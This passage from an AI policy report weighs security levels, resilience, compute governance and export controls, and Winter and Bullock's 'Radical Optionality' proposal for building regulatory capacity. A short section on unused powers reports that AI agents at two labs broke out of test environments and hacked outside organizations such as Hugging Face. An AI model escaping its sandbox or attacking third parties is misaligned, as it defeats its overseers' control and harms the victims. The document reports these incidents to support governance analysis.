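Rivals would also see less, and might assume the worst. Participants in the Washington roundtable warned that limited transparency could increase the risk of miscalculation between the United States and China. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 China's intelligence chief, Chen Yixin, named an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. If such models were kept in sealed facilities, Chinese officials would have less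 evidence about what they could do and more reason to suspect a secret project. Regular briefings and inspections could reduce this danger, although each person admitted could also leak information.

The highest level of security might also come too late. Lifland and colleagues expect an AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, at least a year before Thiergart and colleagues' target date. If a rival copied the weights in the meantime, nobody could take them back. Even the plan to switch on level 5 within six months could be too slow. If the takeoff lasted six months, a company that waited for it to begin would finish securing its models just as the takeoff ended.

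Whether security is a no-regret measure depends on how much of it is meant. Raising companies to a solid level 3 is close to no-regret, because criminals are a threat in every world and most of the work extends ordinary good practice. Designing level 5 facilities and ordering hardware with long delivery times is low-regret. If the facilities turn out to be unnecessary or late, some of the money is wasted, but companies can continue their research in the meantime. Operating at level 5 now would be a hedge, because it would slow research and hide it from view in every world to prevent a disaster in some.

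Whether a measure is no-regret also depends on who is considering it. A company that adopts strong security alone falls behind its competitors. If a government requires strong security of all its companies, much of that disadvantage disappears, except where foreign rivals use the delay to catch up.

### Resilience

Defensive resilience is the ability to withstand and recover from harm. It includes repairing vulnerable software, protecting power grids, detecting outbreaks early and being able to produce vaccines quickly. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), Brian Jackson argues that resilience is a source of national advantage as well as a safety measure.

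The "pentathlon" consists of five races. Countries compete to develop human-level AI, to adopt AI across their economies, to dominate the global market for it, and to use it for military and intelligence purposes. They also have to avoid a race to the bottom on safety. Jackson expects AI accidents and misuse to become normal, so the benefit a country has left after subtracting the damage matters in the long run. A country that develops advanced AI first could lose to one that starts later but handles accidents and misuse better.

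A calculation with invented numbers shows when this would happen. Suppose AI brings the winner of the technology race 100 units of benefit and 90 units of damage a year, a net gain of 10. The runner-up starts two years later and gets the same benefit, but its damage is 5 percent lower, at 85.5 units, so it gains 14.5 a year. It catches up with the winner's total after about six and a half years. If the winner's damage is only 20 units and the runner-up's is still 5 percent lower, catching up takes 162 years. Resilience therefore gives a large competitive advantage only if AI does great damage, and Jackson agrees that it matters less in the more favorable futures.

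Jackson considers four scenarios, which range from a large net benefit to a large net cost. This comes closer to a world-by-world test than the roundtable did, but the paper deliberately sets aside extinction, radical abundance and a first mover with a massive and lasting advantage. Resilience would help least in some of these worlds. Early detection of outbreaks would be little use against a superintelligence that had already taken control, and if a rival had an overwhelming lead, there might be no long race for the runner-up to win. The scenarios also don't separate a fast takeoff from a slow one, although many defenses take years to install.

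Biological defenses do best on this test, because natural diseases are a threat however AI develops. Jackson notes that stronger biosecurity would address known weaknesses even if AI never helps anyone make a pathogen. Cleaner indoor air and better disease monitoring could also be worth their cost for this reason. Laboratory research on dangerous pathogens is riskier, because a pathogen could escape, or a rival could mistake the research for a weapons program.

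Protecting infrastructure from hackers is also worthwhile in most scenarios, since criminals already attack it. Jackson warns that companies may invest too little because they would still be exposed through connections to less careful firms, which is a reason for governments to coordinate the work. Keeping manual controls and backup communications in case AI systems fail is more clearly insurance. Jackson accepts that these fallbacks can be inefficient and expensive to maintain, so a country where AI proved very reliable would have paid for something it rarely used.

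The most general danger is overconfidence. If officials believe that society can absorb any shock, they may let dangerous models spread more freely. That would do the most harm where offense has the advantage, which is also where society most needs the defenses.

The verdicts below are judgments from applying the test, and better estimates of costs or of rivals' reactions could change them.

| Measure | Where it pays most | Where it could backfire | Verdict |
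|---|---|---|---|
| Contingency planning and war games | Fast takeoff, with little time to improvise | Small lead, if a rival mistakes an exercise for a real plan | Close to no-regret |
| Company security up to level 3 | Offense advantage, with criminals seeking dangerous models | No clear case, though it gains little if similar models are free to download | Close to no-regret |
| Preparing for level 5 without switching it on | Large lead, if the facilities are ready before takeoff | Early, fast takeoff, if officials rely on protection that comes too late | Low-regret |
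| Operating at level 5 | Fast takeoff, large lead and offense advantage | Small lead with a suspicious rival, or a defense advantage where secrecy slows useful work | Hedge |
| Cyber defenses for infrastructure | Slow takeoff and offense advantage, with time to install them | Offense advantage, if overconfident officials let dangerous models spread | Close to no-regret |
| Disease monitoring, clean air and vaccine capacity | Offense advantage, especially in a slow takeoff | Offense advantage, if the work includes risky pathogen research | No-regret if it avoids such research |
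| Manual fallbacks for AI systems | Any world with frequent AI accidents | Any world with very reliable AI, where upkeep costs more than it saves | Low-regret |

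## Compute governance as a shared tool for different strategies

Security can stop a rival from stealing a finished model. Compute governance works earlier, by affecting who has the chips to build one. Supporters of all three main strategies want compute governance, but they want different forms of it. A government seeking strategic advantage wants to keep chips away from rivals, while one seeking a moratorium needs its rivals to let inspectors count the chips they already have.

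### Why governments can control chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons why computing power is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips in a data center that uses a lot of electricity, so it is hard to hide. A seller can refuse to hand over a chip, whereas anyone with access can copy data, algorithms or a trained model. Officials can count chips and measure their speed. And a few companies dominate several steps of the supply chain. The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and only ASML in the Netherlands sells the machines that print their finest patterns.

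Regulators often measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, and a common threshold is 10²⁶, or a hundred trillion trillion. Nvidia's H200 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40 percent of that in a real training run. A run of 10²⁶ operations would therefore take 30,000 H200s a little over three months. The chips and their cooling would draw roughly 40 megawatts, as much as about 30,000 American homes. A power company would notice a customer that large, but a few hundred chips in an office basement could easily go undetected.

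### The tools, from least to most intrusive

The mildest tool is requiring developers to report large training runs. Governments can set this up within months of passing a law, because developers already know how much computing power they use. In the European Union, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will pass 10²⁵ operations. In 2023, President Biden ordered American developers to report runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California has since used the 10²⁶ threshold in a law on safety plans and serious incidents. Reporting supports cooperative development, since regulators cannot apply shared rules to developers they don't know about, but it relies on developers to tell the truth.

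The next tool is customer checks by cloud providers, which rent out computing power over the internet. Like a bank opening an account, the provider finds out who the customer is and what the service is for. Without these checks, a developer that cannot buy chips can rent them abroad. At a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

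AiSeek's *NVIDIA to introduce Fleet Intelligence in 2025* (2026) reports that an American rule on remote access took effect on November 19. Downing (2026) reports in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that Nvidia has also given its overseas cloud partners a 51 percent non-Chinese quota. The quota still allows a great deal of Chinese use, and a customer can hide behind a front company.

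Location verification checks where each chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip answers with a digital signature that no other chip can produce, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it is at most 600 kilometers away and cannot be in China. A slow answer is weaker evidence of location, because the network may be busy.

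The industry has disagreed about whether chip tracking is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking rules in the proposed US Chip Security Act "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

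Nvidia's own product is better evidence than either statement. Its Fleet Intelligence software uses response times and other server data to check whether chips are where they should be. It covers more than 100,000 chips, and on November 30 Nvidia required newer cloud providers outside the United States to use it, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). A smuggler would not install the software, but inspectors could visit when a chip stops responding.

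The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require some form of verification, which could be "periodic" audits instead of signals. Rehman (2026), who is not a lawyer, rightly objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspections have to be random or at very short notice, because otherwise the owner can move the chips beforehand.

Export controls forbid selling chips, or the machines that make them, without a license. A government can impose them quickly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), for example, took effect on the day of publication. Enforcing them takes much longer. Export controls serve strategic advantage because they slow a rival without slowing the leader. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) credits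 American chip controls with helping to keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead so far, although Chinese companies are finding ways around the controls.

More intrusive tools would monitor or limit what the chips do. In one design, a chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the model it is training. Inspectors later repeat a short, randomly chosen part of the training from the developer's records and check that the fingerprints match. Another design puts devices on the cables between groups of chips to cap the traffic between them. This would block large training runs, because chips training one large model exchange huge amounts of data. Existing models could keep running, because chips that answer users' questions can work in small, separate groups.

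Such methods would make a moratorium much easier to verify, especially if they let a country prove that it is complying without revealing its models. But new chip features probably take at least two years to design and manufacture, and they have to resist tampering by an owner who can take the chip apart. No government appears to require them yet.

Treaty inspection is the most intrusive tool. Foreign inspectors would visit data centers, compare the chips there with manufacturers' sales records, and use satellite images and electricity data to look for undeclared sites. Preparing for this takes years. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has a large inspection system, took over a decade to negotiate and came into force more than four years after countries began signing it. No such treaty exists for AI, though the United States and China set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents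 in September 2026, according to AsiaOne.

The invented scores from the worked example show how much inspection might matter. In world 7, a campaign for a moratorium scores 60 points if it succeeds and 10 if it fails and does harm, while staying with cooperative development scores 30. The campaign is not worth trying with a 30 percent chance of success, and it breaks even at 40 percent (0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 10 = 30). If reliable inspection made governments more willing to sign and raised the chance of success to 60 percent, the campaign's expected score would be 40, and the government should go ahead.

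### Which tools keep every strategy open

The set-up times below are rough estimates, and they assume that the political decision has already been made.

| Tool | Time to set up | Late 2026 | Strategy it serves most | Effect on the other strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting of large training runs | Months | In force in the EU, partial in the US | Cooperative development | Keeps them open |
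| Customer checks by cloud providers | Months | New American rule on remote access | Cooperative development, or strategic advantage if aimed at one country | Depends on whom providers turn away |
| Location verification | About a year | Nvidia software in use, law pending | Strategic advantage now, a moratorium later | Keeps them open if both sides trust the data |
| Export controls | Days to months | In force and tightening | Strategic advantage | Makes cooperation harder |
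| On-chip or network verification | Several years | No known government requirement | Moratorium | Keeps them open |
| Treaty inspection | Many years | No treaty | Moratorium | Also supports shared rules, but exposes a leader's projects |

Reporting and location verification are useful under every strategy because governments can collect the information before deciding how to use it. A government that knows where the chips are can look for smugglers, choose which developers to test, or give treaty inspectors a starting list. Reporting probably comes close to passing the no-regret test, but export controls do not, because they can do harm when cooperation is the best strategy.

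The same tool can also favor different strategies depending on who controls it. If only the US government can read the location data, the Chinese government will see the system as surveillance. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in a chip the company made for the Chinese market. A system that both governments can inspect would take longer to design, but they could use it in a treaty.

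### American chip policy in 2025 and 2026

American chip export policy changed direction several times in two years. Caixin Global's *Detailed Explanation of New US Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025) describes a rule, announced by the Biden administration in January 2025, that required a license to export advanced chips to any country but treated some countries differently. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May. On December 8, 2025, Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China.

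The Bureau of Industry and Security put this into effect in January 2026, when it began reviewing such license applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions, which included enough supply for American buyers, independent testing in the United States and safeguards on customers and remote access. The chips passed through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff. The official reason for the sales was to "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

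Very few H200s reached China. Li (2026) reports in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries were still negligible in July, even though more Chinese buyers had licenses. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Beijing let the first H200s in for ByteDance and Tencent in August, but each company had to keep most of its allowance of up to 100,000 chips outside the mainland. Nvidia said on November 17 that it would stop selling the chip in China, according to *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026).

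Congress may soon make the policy stricter and harder to reverse. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes three bills that are due to join the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, to China for at least 18 months, and also targets remote access. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks. The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied countries 150 days to align their controls.

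Export controls have also spread from chips to models. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain a license before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or giving any foreigner access to them, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

Being able to change a policy this quickly is useful for hedging. The drawback is that Chinese companies, which need many years to build chip factories, have to plan for the strictest policy Washington might adopt, whatever it allows this year.

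### China's draft controls

On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls of its own on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. They cover models, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) and computing clusters. Exporters had to start registering certain transfers immediately, although public consultation stayed open until November 15.

According to the Chinese magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), the draft would restrict technology for models that meet any one of several criteria. These include training with at least 10²⁶ operations, having at least 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and ranking among the world's ten most capable models. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 all exceed the parameter threshold. The draft would also ban the export of models trained on China's most sensitive data.

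The controls have large exemptions. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs, and the controls would not apply to technology that is already public. They would therefore cover the closed ERNIE 5.0 but not the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. This could give a company that wants to expand abroad a reason to publish its model's weights, which is irreversible.

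China's commerce ministry says one aim of the draft is to prevent misuse, such as AI that writes malicious software by itself. The draft also protects China's own technology, so in practice it serves a Chinese version of strategic advantage. Beijing's choice of 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as California's, is still somewhat encouraging for cooperation because it gives negotiators a common definition of a large training run if they ever want one.

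The immediate effect may be more restrictions. The trade expert Wendy Cutler warned that the United States might retaliate, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026).

### How the tools weaken with time

Compute governance becomes less effective as algorithms improve, because developers need less computing power to reach the same ability. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 30,000 chips today would need about 1,300 in three years, and a fixed compute threshold would miss it. Regulators could lower the threshold, but then they would have to monitor many more data centers, and eventually universities and ordinary companies.

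Smuggling and stockpiling also weaken controls. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on December 3 that he believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). In December 2025, American prosecutors unsealed a case involving $160 million of chips, according to Introl's *BIS H200 Export Policy Shift*. At roughly $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, a sixth of what the run of 10²⁶ operations would need, so a few smuggling networks of that size could supply a serious project.

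Prices suggest that the controls still have some effect, though. Downing reports that racks of Nvidia's B300 chips were selling for $2.8 million on the black market in November 2026, after a surge. If smuggling were easy, competition among smugglers would push the price down toward the legal one.

Stockpiles are harder to deal with because new rules rarely apply to chips companies already have. According to The Business Standard's *Did China Exploit a Major US AI Chip Loophole?*, the Commerce Department let existing data centers keep operating when it moved to stop Chinese companies from buying advanced chips through foreign subsidiaries.

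Rivals are building their own chip supply. Introl, a data-center contractor, estimated in *BIS Reverses Course* that the January rule would let China buy 900,000 chips as good as the H200, twice what its own factories could make in 2026, which implies a domestic capacity of about 450,000. The estimate is rough, but even half that capacity would be enough for seven simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ operations each. American controls can therefore limit the number and size of the large models China trains, but they can no longer keep it below 10²⁶ operations.

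The last change is that *computing shifts from training models to running them*. The AI that solved a Millennium Prize problem did so after its initial training. Running many copies of a model can take as many chips as training it, but the copies can be spread over many sites, where they are harder to detect. A rule based only on training operations would not cover them. China's draft partly addresses this by restricting agents based on their abilities, for example if 60 or more can work together efficiently. Abilities are harder to measure than chips, so regulators who rely on them lose some of the simplicity that made compute governance attractive.

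### Do export controls spoil later cooperation?

Critics of export controls argue that they damage the other strategies in two ways. First, a country trying to cripple its rival's AI industry will find it hard to persuade that rival to admit inspectors. In July 2026, Beijing denounced the three American bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

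The second is that controls give China a reason to make its own chips. A treaty is easiest to verify while nearly all advanced chips come from a few companies whose sales records inspectors can check. If China builds a separate supply chain, inspectors will no longer be able to count its chips from those records. Huang made a commercial version of this argument in April, when he told Patel that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". He had an obvious interest in the sales, but his argument could still be right.

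Supporters reply that China wants to be self-reliant whatever Washington does. When the United States allowed H200 sales, Beijing rationed them, and James reports that domestic chips now dominate the Chinese market. Roy (2026) notes in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had said China was rejecting the H200. Supporters can also point out that the two governments set up their AI dialogue while strict controls were in force, and that Washington could offer to relax the controls in return for inspections.

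The rationing shows that reopening sales in 2026 did not make China dependent on American chips again. The earlier controls may still have had an effect, since years of restrictions may be why Beijing no longer trusts the supply. Its caution proved justified when Nvidia stopped selling the H200 ten months after the rule that allowed the sales.

The diplomatic damage is probably easier to repair than the loss of a shared supply chain, since governments often negotiate with rivals they have sanctioned. Controls on chipmaking machines are a difficult case for anyone who wants to keep a moratorium possible. They make later verification easier by slowing the growth of a separate Chinese chip supply, but of all the controls, they threaten China's plans most directly. They would fit a hedge better if Washington said what China could do to have them lifted.

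### What has to exist years ahead

Governments can write a reporting rule or an export ban in a crisis, but they cannot quickly add verification features to chips already sold. Suppose that governments agree today to build these features into every new AI chip, that designing and manufacturing the chips takes two years, and that the world's computing power doubles every year. The new chips would supply half of all computing power three years after the decision and seven-eighths after five years.

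Governments that decided in December 2026 would reach that point in late 2031. This would be soon enough if the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert is right about 2050, but too late if Patel is right about 2030. On short timelines, the realistic options are software that works on existing chips, such as Nvidia's, and devices that technicians can attach to data-center cables.

Both would be far more useful with a register of who bought each chip and where it went. Manufacturers can start one now at little cost. Reconstructing the sales years later, after chips have passed through several owners and countries, would be slow and incomplete. American and Chinese engineers would also need to test verification equipment together well before a treaty, because neither government is likely to rely on a device it has not had time to try to break.

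## Building the power to regulate before using it

A register of chips is useful only to a government that has people who can interpret it and the legal authority to act on what they find. That expertise and authority also take years to build. In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Winter and Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, propose that governments start building both now, while regulating AI only lightly for the time being. Their strategy aims to leave democratic governments with as many good choices as possible, and they would spend almost any amount of public money on it.

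### The four assumptions

Winter and Bullock assume a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. This is easy to grant because Patel's date of 2030 falls well within that period, and even the Forecasting Research Institute's more cautious experts see a real chance of AGI by the late 2030s. In a shorter version of the argument, Bullock (2026) asks readers to accept only "some possibility" within about 15 years.

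They also assume deep uncertainty about what such AI will be able to do, what dangers it will bring and how best to govern it. The spread of forecasts supports this assumption too.

The assumption most open to dispute is that governments will inevitably oversee a technology with major military uses. Winter and Bullock compare AI to nuclear weapons, which almost nobody thinks private citizens should be free to buy. If oversight is inevitable, the choice is how well to do it. Events since they wrote lend this some support. In June, the US Commerce Department wanted to restrict access to Anthropic's models but lacked a suitable tool, so it used export controls.

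The last assumption is that the capacity to oversee AI takes years to build, so governments cannot wait until they need it. The European Union launched its AI Office in 2024 and could not fine the developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. A government that started today and took equally long would be ready around the end of 2028. That is early enough for the Forecasting Research Institute's median date of 2050, but too late for the 2027 forecast by Lifland and colleagues.

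### Neither the market alone nor strict precaution

Libertarian writers such as Adam Thierer favor "permissionless innovation", in which governments enforce existing laws and encourage voluntary standards. Winter and Bullock have some sympathy for this, because they think overregulation of nuclear energy probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths as people kept breathing pollution from other fuels. But they argue that the libertarian position usually depends on an unstated belief that AI will not become very powerful. If it does, governments will step in, and unprepared ones may write rules that are too harsh or that hurt companies without protecting anyone.

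Strict precaution would bar developers from building a system until they had proved it safe. Winter and Bullock object that this ignores the harm a ban can do. Some scholars reply that extinction would be so bad that even a small chance of it outweighs any ordinary benefit. Winter and Bullock answer that restrictions in democracies might not reduce the danger, because authoritarian states would continue their research. They add that AI might prevent a catastrophe such as a pandemic.

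That answer works better against a ban in one country than against an international moratorium, which would bind the authoritarian states too. Winter and Bullock think a treaty would be bad policy, but they mainly argue that it has no realistic chance in the near future. A supporter of a moratorium could accept that and still want governments to prepare for one.

They also doubt that governments can write good detailed rules in advance. In 1992, Congress passed a law on home taping of music, and the personal computer soon made most of the law obsolete. Rules are also hard to remove.

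### What governments would build

| Measure | In place by late 2026 | What Winter and Bullock would add |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential reports to regulators | EU requirement; the US abandoned a proposed federal rule | A US federal requirement, then independent audits |
| Published safety plans | State laws in California and New York | One federal law to replace them |
| Whistleblower protection | EU protection for reporting breaches of its AI Act; narrow protection in California for reporting catastrophic risks | US federal protection for reporting serious dangers, even if nobody has broken a law |
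| Government testing | Institutes in Britain and the US, and the EU's AI Office | A legal mandate and more money for the American institute |
| Updatable definitions | Partly, in the EU | Definitions that agencies can revise without a new law |
| Security standards | Some early American work | Detailed voluntary standards, with compliance a condition of federal contracts |
| Hiring | The British institute recruits from leading AI companies | Faster hiring, better pay and a reserve of private experts for emergencies |

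Because anyone can check a published plan, it has to leave out trade secrets and details of a company's defenses. A confidential report can include them, but only the agency's staff can check it.

The argument for protecting whistleblowers even when nobody has broken a law is that AI law still covers little. By April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. Winter and Bullock note that releasing a similar model without warning could have done great harm but would probably have been legal. California's law protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risks, so an engineer on another team who reported the danger might have had no protection.

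Definitions matter because AI changes faster than statutes. A 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model, and the final training run for its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million. The legislature would have needed a new bill to change the threshold, while an agency could have changed it much sooner. But agencies answer less directly to voters than legislatures do, and the US Supreme Court has recently limited how much power Congress can hand to them. Winter and Bullock accept some loss of accountability but would limit what agencies can redefine and keep elected officials in charge of the agencies.

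### The powers and staff that exist now

The EU has the broadest powers over leading models. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information and access to a model for testing, require a developer to reduce risks, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release, which is especially useful for open models.

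The Commission prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", in which its staff and a company discuss how the company assesses and reduces risks. It keeps the stronger powers for cases where talking is not enough.

The EU's AI Office is shorter of staff than of legal powers. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported in July that the office had 145 employees, with 34 on its regulation and compliance team and 38 on its AI safety team. The Commission had asked for 38 more, subject to the 2027 budget. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation from the group Pour Demain that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The compliance and safety teams together have 72 people, less than half that number.

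Britain's AI Security Institute gets roughly ten times as much funding as its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), although most of the leading developers are American. The two sometimes test models together before release. Winter and Bullock think even the British budget is far too small for a government that takes transformative AI seriously.

US states have done more than Congress to regulate AI. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require leading developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, much like those many of them already published voluntarily. In 2025, Congress considered barring states from enforcing AI laws for up to ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the proposal. Winter and Bullock opposed the proposal because it would have removed the states' rules without replacing them. Congress passed only 27 laws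 in 2023, so it might have taken a long time to correct the mistake.

### What preparation costs

Winter and Bullock claim that their measures would barely burden companies. This seems right for reporting. They say the abandoned American rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. The companies suggested changes but did not object to the basic idea. Running the tests described in the email takes more work than sending it, but the leading developers run such tests anyway.

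Other measures could cost more. Winter and Bullock admit that audits are more burdensome than reports. Security costs depend on how high governments set the standard, and companies that rely on federal contracts have little real choice about meeting it, even if it is nominally voluntary.

Winter and Bullock argue that a 5 percent chance of "some positive impact" on the transition to transformative AI would justify a measure's cost in public money a thousand times over, even if there were a 95 percent chance of the measure being wasted.

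This argument would justify too many programs because it ignores how much each one might reduce the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that preventing a catastrophe is worth $100 trillion, and that a $1 billion program has a 5 percent chance of lowering the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 10,000. The expected benefit is 0.05 × 0.0001 × $100 trillion = $500 million, half the cost. If the program might instead lower the probability by 1 in 1,000, the expected benefit is $5 billion, five times the cost. The argument also gives a government no way to choose among a hundred promising programs, and a 5 percent chance of making things worse could cancel the gain.

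Winter and Bullock partly answer this by limiting the claim to realistic measures that seem likely to do more good than harm. Their argument is also more convincing for small programs. With the same $100 trillion at stake, a $100 million increase in a testing institute's budget would break even if it had a 5 percent chance of lowering the risk by one in 50,000. That supports budgets much larger than today's, but not unlimited ones. Winter and Bullock would also spend political capital almost without limit, and that is harder to expand than a budget.

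They call their proposals "win-win" but accept that most of the measures would be redundant if AI progress stalled. A government would then have paid for inspectors it did not need. The package as a whole is therefore low-regret rather than win-win.

### Powers that nobody uses

A legal power gives a government little flexibility if officials cannot or will not use it. Europe faced its first test of this almost immediately. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and hacked other organizations, including the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. The Commission asked both companies for information in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing their replies in early December, and that formal investigations could open that month or in January.

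The AI Act may not apply to the two incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during tests. In *'AI must remain under human direction'*, Constantin (2026) reported in October that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covered them. People familiar with the investigation told Bloomberg that the companies might still have failed to assess the risks of their internal research properly.

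Using the powers could also provoke US retaliation. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump threatened the EU with "a very big price". The policy researcher Chloé Touzet told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years.

In the worked example, a draft agreement for an emergency pause raised the hedge's score in world 3 from 25 to 40, on the assumption that governments would use it there. If they might not, and an unused agreement does no good, the 15-point gain is uncertain. If preparing the agreement also lowers the hedge's score by two points in each of the other seven worlds, the total loss is 14 points, so the agreement raises the hedge's expected value only if the chance of use is above 93 percent. If the loss is half a point in each world, the chance has to be above only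 about 23 percent. Preparations that do little harm in other worlds can therefore be worthwhile even if officials will probably hesitate, but more harmful ones are worthwhile only if officials are very likely to act.

In the Commission's defense, regulators ordinarily send questions before opening a formal case, and the companies would have had less reason to answer without its new powers. Practice may also make officials more ready to act. The Washington research group CNAS (2025) recommends regular exercises for government, companies and nonprofits, and a review after each real incident.

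Winter and Bullock want governments to act once it becomes "clear" that regulation is needed, but they do not say what evidence would make it clear. They mention rules that take effect when a specified condition is met, but do not propose any conditions. A government that has built every power they recommend could still argue about whether regulation is needed until it is too late.

### Powers that officials abuse

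Winter and Bullock also consider the opposite worry, that a government given new powers will look for reasons to use them. They reply that their list contains no sweeping powers, since testers and whistleblowers supply information but cannot shut a company down. They deliberately left out broader emergency powers. In their view, the US government already appeared to be misusing such powers to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract dispute with the Department of War. But in a real emergency, a government might need those powers to exclude a company from defense supply chains or force it to change a model.

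Winter and Bullock's main safeguard is oversight by elected officials, which in the United States means Congress and the White House. This offers little protection if the White House is the source of the abuse. A reader of Bullock's article added that the Supreme Court ruled on June 29, 2026, that the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, which makes it harder to build an expert agency that outlasts one administration. They also suggest allowing officials to use only AI systems that reliably refuse illegal orders, but nobody can yet guarantee that a system will.

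The best reply to this objection is that the alleged abuses did not depend on any of the new measures. A government without good testers would still have its older, blunter powers, but less evidence when it used them. The risk of abuse is greatest for definitions, because an agency that can decide which companies a law covers could use the law against a political enemy.

### Whether light rules now simply suit industry

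AI companies already support much of the program. OpenAI and Anthropic have both suggested expanding CAISI's role, and some leading companies have asked for audits. A critic could reasonably suspect that these companies favor preparing now and regulating later because the regulation may never come.

Winter and Bullock reply that people who want stricter rules should support these measures anyway, because stricter rules will not pass soon and would work better with competent regulators. That is a good reason to support the measures, but it does not show that governments should delay stricter rules. During the delay, companies may release models that nobody can recall, and may grow powerful enough to block the regulation the new agencies were preparing for. Winter and Bullock discuss the difficulty of undoing bad rules much more than that of undoing a bad release.

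MIRI also wants governments to start by building an "off switch", but expects they will probably have to use it. The two camps could therefore work together for some time on reporting, testing and security, but would eventually disagree about how much evidence of danger a government needs before it acts.

Some proposals would leave most of the work to competing private regulators and let companies choose among them. Winter and Bullock welcome this, but point out that a government office would still need the same expertise to license the regulators and remove bad ones.

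### AGI Rideout

A country can also keep its options open in relation to rivals. Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy draws on the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Its main parts are making the US AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons quickly. Rivals would have no strong reason to attack first if they could gain little by doing so.

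Mazarr, who also works at RAND, describes a related plan in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, gather better intelligence on AI progress, keep investing so as not to fall far behind, and protect their societies against AI-enabled attacks. He offers this as an alternative to the deterrence proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy*, in which each side would threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance. He objects that neither country could destroy hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that it isn't obvious when to strike.

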